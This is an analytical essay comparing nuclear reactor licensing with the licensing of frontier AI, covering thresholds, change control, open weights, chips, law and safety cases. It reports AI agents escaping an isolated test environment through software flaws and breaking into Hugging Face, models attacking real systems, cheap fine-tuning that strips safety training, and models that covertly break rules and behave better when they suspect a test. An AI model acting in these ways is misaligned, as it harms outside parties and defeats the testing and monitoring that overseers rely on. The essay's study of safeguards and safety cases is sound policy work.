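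The AI incidents of 2026 did far less damage than Chernobyl. Hugging Face said that the agents viewed five customer datasets, and it reported no effect on the other models and data it hosts. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. That is plausible but so far hypothetical, whereas Chernobyl was an actual case.

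Researchers know much less about AI's record than about nuclear power's. California sued OpenAI in November, claiming that the company told investigators of more than 80 cases of lost control but had made only 27 public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim, and the 80 cases were not necessarily successful attacks. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that AI companies and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of cases of misbehaviour across the major companies, and wants developers to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

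Even a complete log would be hard to turn into an accident rate. An accident-free year at one reactor is evidence about the next year, because the plant will have changed little, but an accident-free year for one AI model is weaker evidence about its more capable successor. The log would still be valuable for its warnings. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the operators recovered in time. The manufacturer's engineers wanted clearer instructions for other plants, but the advice did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, where the same type of valve stuck open 18 months later. OpenAI similarly had signs of trouble in May that did not reach the right people by July.

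### What the hazards have in common

Reactors and frontier models both pose a small chance of severe harm, and years without a disaster can lead people to think there is no danger. Most people who could be hurt have not agreed to the risk. Residents downwind of a reactor may buy their power elsewhere, and Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's test when the agents broke in. Economists call such harm to outsiders an external cost, and it justifies some government control even when a company manages its own risks sensibly.

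A serious accident can also damage companies that had nothing to do with it. Victor argues that Three Mile Island did more than anything else to destroy American confidence in nuclear power, and that reactor owners realised they were "hostages of each other", so they began inspecting one another's plants. He expects AI companies to face similar pressure. That pressure may be weaker for AI, because a utility usually needed public officials to approve a new reactor and local opposition could delay it, whereas many people use chatbots regardless of what their neighbours think. A frightening AI accident could still lead Congress to restrict careful and careless developers alike.

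### If the worst case has no known limit

Some people argue that because AI's dangers have no known upper limit, governments should control it more strictly than reactors. They reason that a larger possible loss should require a smaller chance of its happening. Suppose a government tolerates a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people, an average of one death per century. To keep the same average for an event that killed all eight billion people alive, it could tolerate a yearly chance of only one in 800 billion.

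The arithmetic is sound, but applying it to every conceivable danger would rule out almost any powerful technology, because someone could imagine a way for it to cause human extinction and no developer could prove that the chance was below one in 800 billion. If the loss were treated as infinite, even the tiniest chance would justify a ban. The benefits could also be enormous, for example if AI helped prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill millions. Regulators therefore need evidence that a particular model could plausibly cause a catastrophe before they apply a much stricter standard. METR's finding that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk would count against treating them like the most dangerous systems anyone can imagine.

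The argument for strict control is more convincing when it concerns practical precautions. Anthropic admitted that its testing had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. For decades, reactor designers have used several independent layers against a hazard whose size they can calculate. AI companies would have to improve considerably just to match them, and the unknown worst case for AI is a good reason to require at least that standard.

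Others draw the opposite lesson about licensing. They argue that no official can honestly certify a model as safe if nobody can say how much harm it could do. A reactor licence also allows some risk, but the NRC can compare a plant's barriers with a known quantity of radioactive material, while an AI regulator could not be sure that its chosen level of protection was enough.

An opponent of regulation may conclude from that uncertainty that licensing is pointless, while Sanders and Casar can use it to support a ban on superintelligence. They disagree about whether the developer should be free to proceed while nobody knows the limit. Reactor licensing puts the burden of that uncertainty on the applicant, and it can do this without stopping the whole industry because applicants usually have a way to supply the missing evidence.

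An AI licence could certify specific safeguards rather than the safety of the model as a whole. An inspector could check that a test computer has no internet connection, that the model's weights are protected from theft and that a monitor can stop a run. These checks would not catch everything. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment meant to isolate them by using previously unknown software flaws. But some failures are easier to find. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours because the system did not stop it automatically. An inspector could have tested the automatic stop without knowing how capable the model was.

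## What an AI licence would cover

An American reactor licence names the plant's operator, design and site, which usually stay the same for decades. A frontier model can move to another data centre overnight, and its developer may replace it within months. Drafters of an AI licensing law therefore have to choose what the licence names, and their choice determines which dangers it covers.

Illinois has come closest to licensing frontier AI. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The bill's official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state from 1 January 2027 unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement lists the company's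 owners, offices and contacts. The law creates a register rather than a licence, because the state cannot reject a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous, and a company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year, that is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

### The training run, the model or the release

A licence for a training run, the "development licence" that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, would resemble a reactor's construction permit. It would cover models that a company never releases, such as the research model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. But the regulator would have to decide whether to grant it before anyone knew what the model could do.

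The law would also have to define a training run. A company can train a model in the spring and use as much computation again in the autumn on reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for correct answers. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. The definition does not mention computation used to generate training examples with another model, though training on such examples can pass on that model's abilities with relatively little computing.

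A licence for a model would work more like the NRC's certification of a standard reactor design. One approval could cover thousands of copies, because they are identical. The regulator would have to specify whether the approval covered the weights alone or also the filters and monitoring around them. A company that later published the weights would be offering a different and probably riskier product, since users could remove the protections.

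A release is the easiest event for a government to see, and a release licence would interfere least with research. It would miss anything that happens before release, and legal definitions can exclude still more. In California's SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A release licence using that definition would not have covered Anthropic's 2026 incidents, which happened while an outside firm was running tests. California covers internal use separately, by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

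### The developer, the use or the computing facility

A licence could instead cover the company, as Jayapal's proposed charters would. The regulator would examine the company's security, testing and management, and its approval would remain valid when the company replaced a model. Reactor licensing includes a similar check of the applicant's technical competence. A company licence would apply to secret projects and unreleased models, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so the licence would need conditions for models with particular abilities. It would also not cover customers who misuse a model or people who modify a published one.

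Licensing each use of AI, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices, suits harms that depend on the setting. It fails when the harm happens before any regulated use, as it did at Hugging Face.

The data centre is the nearest match to a reactor site. It has a fixed location, and its demand for electricity makes it hard to hide. An inspector could check the locks, the network connections and the number of chips. But the owner often rents computers to other companies and may not know what they are training. A developer can also split its work among several sites. A facility licence would therefore work best alongside a duty on data-centre owners to identify their largest customers.

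The federal FRONTIER Act would license none of these. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill introduced in July would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. The government would then have to judge the competence of a few auditors, which is easier than judging every model, but it would depend on auditors whom the developers pay.

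Of these choices, licensing the company and setting conditions on its most dangerous projects would probably leave the fewest gaps. Such a licence could cover training, internal use and release without requiring a full application for each new version.

### Thresholds for computation and revenue

Whatever the licence covers, the law needs a way to exempt everyone else. California and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning additions or multiplications. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure but would let officials adjust it. The Sanders-Casar bill would start its pause at 10^25. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, though a developer may try to rebut the presumption.

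Computation is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it becomes a poorer guide to ability as training methods improve. If a model needs 10^26 operations today to reach some dangerous ability, and the computation required falls by two-thirds each year, a model could reach the same ability with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations a year from now. That rate is close to the one estimated by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Their range of uncertainty ran from five to 14 months, and halving every five months would mean a 5.3-fold improvement each year.

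| Time from now | Operations needed, improving threefold a year | Operations needed, improving 5.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss new models with this ability almost immediately. A threshold of 10^25 would miss them after about 25 months at the slower rate, or 17 months at the faster one. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so the compute needed for dangerous abilities may fall at a different rate. The calculation also leaves out improvements from giving a finished model more time to work on each problem, which SB 53's definition does not count.

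Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. If lawmakers want to watch the most advanced models, they can ignore an ability that has become ordinary. If they are worried about a specific danger, such as help with making a pathogen, the ability may be just as dangerous when a cheaper model has it. Society may have better defences by then, but lawmakers cannot assume so. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and could need further legislation.

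The revenue test creates a different gap, because revenue is a better measure of whether a developer can afford an audit than of whether it needs one. Both states define a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding the test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no product would not be large, however powerful its model. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about any model it deployed, but it would not have to publish and follow a safety framework or, in Illinois, undergo the annual independent audit that begins in 2028.

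A better law could use computation to decide which developers must test their models, then use the test results to decide which ones need a licence. It would also have to review its thresholds regularly. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Singer, Bateman and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, treats which companies to cover as one of the main choices still facing the state. The choice will also matter outside California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national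 standard, because developers will operate their models in those states.

### Changes after approval

Nuclear plant owners replace equipment and rewrite procedures all the time. The NRC would be overwhelmed if it had to approve every change, so regulation 50.59 lets owners make many of them without its approval. An earlier version required approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question". Owners applied this test inconsistently, and a new rule replaced it with more detailed criteria (Federal Register, 1999).

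Under the current text of the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the owner starts with the plant's Final Safety Analysis Report. If the change would alter the technical specifications, the owner must apply for a licence amendment. Otherwise the owner checks the change against eight criteria, and if it meets any of them, the NRC must approve it beforehand.

Under four of the criteria, the owner needs approval for a change that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident already in the report, or in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety. Two more cover changes that could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. Another covers any change that would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material.

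The last criterion applies when the owner departs from the approved method of calculating safety, so that an owner can't make a weaker plant look acceptable by switching to a more favourable calculation. If a change meets none of the eight criteria, the owner can go ahead but must keep a written explanation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

*Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026, would loosen this test. Owners could use calculated changes in the frequency of core damage and of large early radioactive releases to show that an increase in accident frequency or malfunction likelihood was minimal. They could also change some methods of analysis without asking the NRC first, if it had already approved their programme for validating such methods. Power Magazine reported that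 the agency hoped to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Some AI changes would fit the existing test well. Suppose the safety analysis for a licensed model assumes that it has no internet access, and the developer then gives it a web browser. The weights are the same, but the model can now harm strangers' computers, which is an accident of a different type, so the developer would need approval. A calculator would create no such possibility, so the developer could add one without approval and keep a record.

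Fine-tuning is harder to judge. An engineer can say which systems depend on a valve, but nobody can list which behaviours will change when training adjusts a model's weights. Nor does the amount of training show how much behaviour will change. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Because the developer could not answer the eight criteria by reasoning about the change, it would have to rerun the licence's safety tests and ask for approval if any result moved by more than an agreed amount.

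Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it memory, divides its work into steps or runs several copies together. New scaffolding can turn a model that answers questions into one that works unattended for days. The July incident involved agents that exchanged messages, so a regulator could reasonably require approval before copies of a model can communicate. But customers write much of this software themselves, and the NRC's test binds only the licence holder. An AI version would need to make developers restrict what customers can build, for example by limiting how long a model may run without a person checking it.

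The criterion about methods would transfer most easily. A company would need permission before replacing a hard test of its model's hacking ability with an easier one. Companies would still have to replace some tests, because models quickly reach nearly full marks on old ones.

All of this assumes a safety report to measure the change against, and no American law yet requires AI developers to produce one like a nuclear plant's. SB 53 makes developers publish a new transparency report when they deploy a "substantially modified" model, but lets large developers define substantial modification in their own frameworks. The NRC also trusts plant owners to judge their own changes, but it requires them to apply the eight criteria.

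A badly drawn line would cause delay. According to K&L Gates, the hearing rules that the NRC published in November usually set a 12-month schedule for proceedings on contested licence amendments. A frontier developer might retire a model before such a proceeding ended.

### Open weights, foreign developers and theft

Regulators can suspend a reactor's licence and keep the plant shut, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. A decision to license publication would therefore be permanent, and the regulator would have to test the model with its safeguards removed, since somebody will remove them.

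In California and Illinois, publishing a model's weights counts as deployment because the definition includes making a model available for copying or modification. But both states define a frontier developer by the computation it uses in training, so someone who uses little computation to strip the safeguards from a published model would normally fall outside both laws.

A comparable open-weight model could be available before a long review ended. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months, and many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

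A licence could still be worthwhile if it gave hospitals, banks and software companies a few months to fix weaknesses a new model could exploit. It would help less with dangers that a few months of preparation would do little to reduce.

A foreign company that wants to build a reactor in the United States needs an American site, and therefore an NRC licence, whereas a foreign AI developer can reach American users by posting its model online. Illinois's registration rule applies to any large developer that operates a model even partly in the state, but officials would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American business. A federal law could ban American cloud companies from hosting unlicensed foreign models. This would keep those models out of most commercial products, but anyone with enough hardware could still run a private copy.

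Someone who steals a model's weights would not apply for a licence either, so the regulator has to rely on the developer's security. Large developers in California must describe in their published frameworks how they protect unreleased weights, and Illinois will require the same from 2028. But in both states a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The NRC requires plants to report stolen nuclear material within an hour of discovering the loss. An AI licence should include a similar rule, because officials can do much more about a theft before the thief has used the model.

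### Chips as controlled material

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare advanced chips to fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The comparison makes practical sense because a few companies design and make the best chips, and a frontier training run needs many of them. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because governments can detect it, count it and deny people access to it.

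If one chip can do 10^15 operations a second and uses 40 percent of its capacity for useful work, training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips for 90 days. A regulator that kept a register of large chip purchases could find a buyer of that many chips.

The comparison between chips and uranium is weaker in other ways. Enriched uranium has few civilian uses, whereas the chips used to train AI models also run medical research, films and weather forecasts. Chips emit no radiation that instruments could detect at a border, as uranium does. A reactor needs fuel for as long as it runs, but a developer can train a model once and then move the weights to a much smaller set of machines, so restricting chips would not take back a model that already exists.

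The number of chips needed also falls as training methods improve. At a threefold yearly improvement, a project that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in three years, even if chips got no faster. To control the same ability, a government would have to track smaller and smaller purchases, eventually including those of universities and ordinary businesses. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink in this way. Chip controls can therefore help a government find the largest projects and delay some rivals, but they are a poor substitute for a licence that deals with what a model can do.

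### Free speech and administrative law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to laws that require people to get permission before speaking. Reactor licensing does not raise this problem, but a language model produces text. Mark and Scher examine which parts of a model a licensing law could reach.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but not a model's weights. Their main precedent is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a government licence to publish his encryption program. A trial court treated his source code, the version that people can read, as speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, which instructs a machine. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code because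 nobody exchanges ideas by reading trillions of numbers. But the appeals ruling is not binding, and they acknowledge the counterargument that a language model's whole function is expression.

A model's output gets stronger First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that a person produces with a model as that person's speech, partly because the Constitution protects people's right to receive information. A court is less likely to recognise the model itself as a speaker. A licence that depended on the political views in a model's output would therefore be in serious legal trouble. Licensing computing facilities has a legal advantage because the First Amendment does not cover hardware, so a licence could require strong locks on a data centre without the same trouble.

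Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint, the legal term for stopping speech in advance. If the government classified AI research, as it does some nuclear research, courts would presume the restriction unconstitutional unless publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing scheme for releasing models as an "administrative" restraint, because it has procedural safeguards for applicants.

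Those safeguards could make an AI licence quite different from a reactor licence. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban and bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. Reactor licensing puts the burden on the applicant and can take years. Later decisions have relaxed the rule for business licences that do not depend on what someone says, so a licensing law about hacking ability or stolen weights would stand a better chance in court than one about misinformation. If courts applied the film rule in full, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas supporters of licensing mainly want developers to prove that their models are safe.

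Legal authority may be a larger obstacle than free speech. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance, so no existing agency could start licensing models without it. Mark and Scher also worry that the usual process of proposing rules and answering public comments is too slow for AI. Congress could write the main duties into the statute and let the agency adjust technical details such as the compute threshold.

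They consider the risk from the constitutional right to due process negligible, but advise lawmakers to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that has spent a billion dollars on training under a government permit will argue that it is entitled to a fair hearing before officials stop the release. The NRC avoids much of this argument by stating that a construction permit does not guarantee an operating licence, and a law that licensed training separately from release would need the same warning.

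## Showing safety before a licence is granted

A licence applicant has to convince the regulator that a risky activity will be safe before it begins. Reactor applicants do this mostly by calculation, because they can't test a finished plant by breaking its largest cooling pipe. Reviewers accept the calculation because the NRC has settled which kinds of accident to analyse, which assumptions to make and which results are good enough. AI developers have begun to write safety arguments too, but nobody has settled the equivalent points for AI.

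### The American calculation

The applicant starts by listing events that could lead to an accident, such as a burst pipe, a pump that stops or an unplanned rise in power. Reviewers who follow the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2023), a draft revision of their manual, check that the list is broad enough and that the applicant has sorted the events by type and expected frequency. Engineers call the more frequent events transients, which are likely to happen at least once in a plant's life, according to Lochbaum's *Accidents and Transients* (2013). A transient should not damage the plant's fuel. Some fuel damage is acceptable in an accident that will probably never happen, provided that little radioactive material escapes.

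The applicant then picks the design basis accidents. These are usually the worst events of each type, so a plant that withstands them should also withstand milder ones. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, which the French company Areva submitted for an American version of one of its reactors, covers accidents including a control rod shooting out of the core, a fuel handling accident, and a loss of cooling water. The largest pipe break does not always cause the worst loss of cooling water accident, so applicants calculate the effects of breaks of several sizes and in several places.

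Next, under the single-failure rule, the applicant must assume that one more piece of safety equipment fails, and must choose the failure that does the most harm. Applicants generally also assume that the plant has lost outside power, so after a pipe break the worst failure might be an emergency generator that does not start, leaving half the emergency pumps without power. The rule forces designers to install spare equipment, but it does not cover common-cause failures such as the flooded generators at Fukushima.

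An applicant can calculate how a reactor would behave in an accident. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, a rule in the eCFR, covers accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat, and the metal tubes around it, called cladding, get hotter until the emergency pumps refill the vessel. Under the traditional method, the applicant assumes that the reactor was running 2 percent above its licensed power and that the fuel gives off 20 percent more heat after shutdown than a standard estimate predicts. Since 1988 applicants have also been able to use realistic inputs if they calculate the uncertainty and show that the plant will very probably stay within the rule's limits.

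The best-known limit is a peak cladding temperature of 2,200°F, or about 1,200°C. Above roughly that temperature, the zirconium in the cladding reacts quickly with steam, which produces more heat and makes the metal so brittle that it may shatter when cold water reaches it. In 2007, the safety report for the Palo Verde plant in Arizona gave a peak of 2,110°F for the worst break. That is only 90 degrees below the limit, but the pessimistic inputs provide a further margin.

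Before loading fuel, the company tests the equipment the calculation depends on. It measures how much water the emergency pumps deliver and how quickly the generators start, and it pressurises the containment building to look for leaks. If a pump delivers less water than the calculation assumed, the calculation no longer describes the plant. The company never stages the accident itself, but relies on these tests to check the equipment and on separate experiments to check the physics used in the calculation.

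Those experiments have sometimes surprised engineers. Around 1971, in a small, electrically heated model reactor in Idaho, most of the emergency water ran out through a broken pipe and never reached the heated rods. The Atomic Energy Commission held long public hearings and then lowered the temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. Engineers later drained a small working reactor at the same site, and its fuel stayed cooler than they had predicted.

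People still argue about the limit on cladding temperature. Because research had identified new ways for cladding to become brittle, the NRC proposed revised criteria in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014). In *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*, it rejected two petitions from Mark Leyse, who thought experiments had shown that parts of the rules were not cautious enough. Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC in 2022 to drop the temperature limit. All of them could argue from measurements of the same physical quantity, which people who disagree about an AI model usually cannot do.

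### Designs that nobody has built

A new kind of reactor may rely on features that no operating plant has tested, such as cooling by gravity instead of pumps. Regulation 50.43 requires the applicant to support each new safety feature with analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination, and to collect enough data to check its computer programs. Westinghouse did much of this work for its gravity-cooled designs with scale models, including one a quarter of full height at Oregon State University.

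The applicant can also build a prototype. The NRC may set extra conditions on the prototype's site, safety features or operation to protect the public during testing. In April 1986, operators at the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II in Idaho disabled its automatic shutdown and switched off its main cooling pumps at full power. The core heated up and expanded, which slowed the chain reaction, and the reactor shut itself down without damage. Kairos Power is taking a similar route with Hermes, a 35-megawatt test reactor in Tennessee that will not generate electricity. The NRC issued a construction permit for Hermes in December 2023.

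A small test reactor contains less radioactive material than a full-sized plant, so a failure can do less harm. AI developers also experiment with small models, but a small model may lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous. A finished model has the same abilities when a company gives it only to testers as when the company sells it. The company can limit the model's access to people and computers during the trial, but it has no equivalent of running a reactor at low power.

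### The British safety case

A British nuclear operator also needs a licence, but its regulator prescribes less about how to show that a plant is safe. The operator must write a safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges whether the argument is good enough. The operator must show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a safety measure unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. ONR inspectors assess the case against published principles, but these are guidance, and an operator can justify a different approach. The ONR can withhold permission at agreed points, such as the first loading of fuel.

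Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases by researchers in safety engineering and law at York. They describe a safety case as a document that the operator develops from the start of a project and maintains until dismantling the system.

British and American safety analyses have a lot in common. The American manufacturer GE Vernova submitted its BWRX-300, a small reactor also proposed for Tennessee, for assessment in Britain. Its *Identification, Categorisation, and Grouping of Postulated Initiating Events and Accident Scenarios* begins with a list of possible events, much as an American application does. The companion chapter, *Deterministic Safety Analysis*, covers only a fuel-handling accident and the worst faults while the reactor is at power. It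 leaves out accidents that damage the core and faults in the fuel storage pool. GE Vernova could submit a partial analysis because this was a preliminary report, written before any operator had asked to build the reactor at a British site.

The American method makes it easier for an applicant to know what will satisfy the regulator, and for outsiders to check whether the applicant has met the requirements. The British method suits unfamiliar technology better because the regulator does not have to write detailed rules for it. But that method requires staff who can recognise a bad argument. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case written to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was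 safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

### Safety cases for AI

Two papers brought the method to frontier AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) aims to prepare companies and regulators to decide whether to train and deploy more advanced systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies use such cases to govern themselves and that governments use them in regulation. The UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases the same year. According to Feakins and colleagues, its researchers have since produced a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks and a sketch of how a company could control a model it does not trust. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

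OpenAI went further after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it called for structured safety documents before any developer continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a "north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that nobody designed.

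The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the measures. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and block further progress above a set level. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise its behaviour. Companies would keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, and a monitor would automatically pause a run before it did harm.

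The list also provides for staff to write down how a run might go wrong, and for the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to approve it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the full list a great improvement on current practice but did not think it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would like the board and technical staff to have a veto, and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

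Feakins and colleagues think most AI safety cases start too late. In their account, developers argue that a model is safe to release because testing found nothing wrong with it, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can point to the engineering decisions that made a crash unlikely as well as to test flights. Feakins and colleagues therefore want evidence about how a company chose its training methods and managed its staff. They also criticise plans for a separate case for each stage of development, because decisions made in training affect what happens when the model is used.

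OpenAI's September guidelines address the first criticism but do not cover the use of finished models inside the company or by the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review between research, internal use and wider release. This would fit the York researchers' approach if OpenAI kept one argument and revised it at each stage. If it wrote three separate documents, a weakness from training could be left out of the later ones.

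### Arguments and evidence

A developer can argue that its model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. If it concedes that the model has this ability, it can argue that safeguards such as filters, monitors and isolated computers would stop the model, or that the model is trustworthy and would not do harm even if it could. For much more powerful systems, Clymer and colleagues add a fourth argument, which relies on the judgement of other AI systems that people have good reason to trust.

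The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it becomes harder to make as models improve. After the July break-in, OpenAI could hardly argue that the models involved were unable to hack into a company. It would have had to argue that its safeguards were adequate or that the models could be trusted.

Safety engineers often set out a case as claims, arguments and evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a company wants to release a fairly weak model through its app and claims that this will not enable an unskilled person to shut down an electricity company's control systems. It argues that the attacker would have to get from the company's office network into the control system, and that the model cannot manage this step. The case might look like this:

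| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has to cross from the office network to the control system | Studies of past attacks and of electricity companies' networks | There is another way in, such as a contractor's stolen password |
| The model cannot make that crossing | It fails all 60 attempts on a realistic copy of a network | It succeeds occasionally, but did not in these attempts |
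| The tests showed its full ability | Testers removed its refusals and gave it good tools and plenty of time | Customers build better tools after release |
| The company will release the model it tested | Records of the weights and settings | A later update makes the model more capable |

The 60 failures don't rule out a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time, because such a model would fail 60 times in a row in nearly one series of tests out of 20 (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). A reviewer could also accept every test result and still reject the case because the attacker has another way in. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for supporting the claim that a model posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with evidence but no argument connecting the two.

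Showing that a model is trustworthy requires evidence about its whole history. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend), set out four claims in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). The developer must be able to say that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that thorough tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to during internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning about subversion. To check these claims, outsiders would need training records and internal logs as well as the finished model. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the developer with lasting access.

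### Why tests of a model prove less

Nuclear engineers can misjudge how a result from a small test rig scales up, but they have a theory for working out which features of the rig must match the plant. No comparable theory relates an AI model's answers in 10,000 test conversations to what it will do when given a new tool or a month-long task.

OpenAI ran into this problem when it let some employees use a model designed for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited use. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper of 13 November, which warns that a model may refuse a harmful request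 when a tester asks once but comply after a user has gradually changed the context. Refusal rates on single prompts may therefore not show how a model behaves with real users.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether training could stop models from covertly breaking rules, for example by hiding information from users. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in OpenAI's o3 model, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that belief, the models misbehaved less, and when they weakened it, the models misbehaved more. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models behaving better because they thought they were being tested, and the 0.4 percent figure may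 understate how often o3 would covertly break rules in ordinary use.

Fuel cladding heats up the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen is a closer precedent for this problem. It sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Regulators in Europe and the United States responded by testing cars on the road. An AI regulator could similarly monitor how a model behaves in real use, but it would then learn about the danger only after allowing some exposure to it.

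OpenAI's proposed limit on test recognition would help if models reliably wrote down when they suspected a test, but a model that noticed a test without mentioning it would pass. Models can also mistake real systems for simulations and attack them, as Anthropic's models did.

Evaluators are also running out of sufficiently hard tests. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos had already scored at least 16 hours, and METR could not tell how far above that the model's time horizon was. To measure further, evaluators have to write longer tasks and find skilled people to attempt them, and by then developers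 may have better models.

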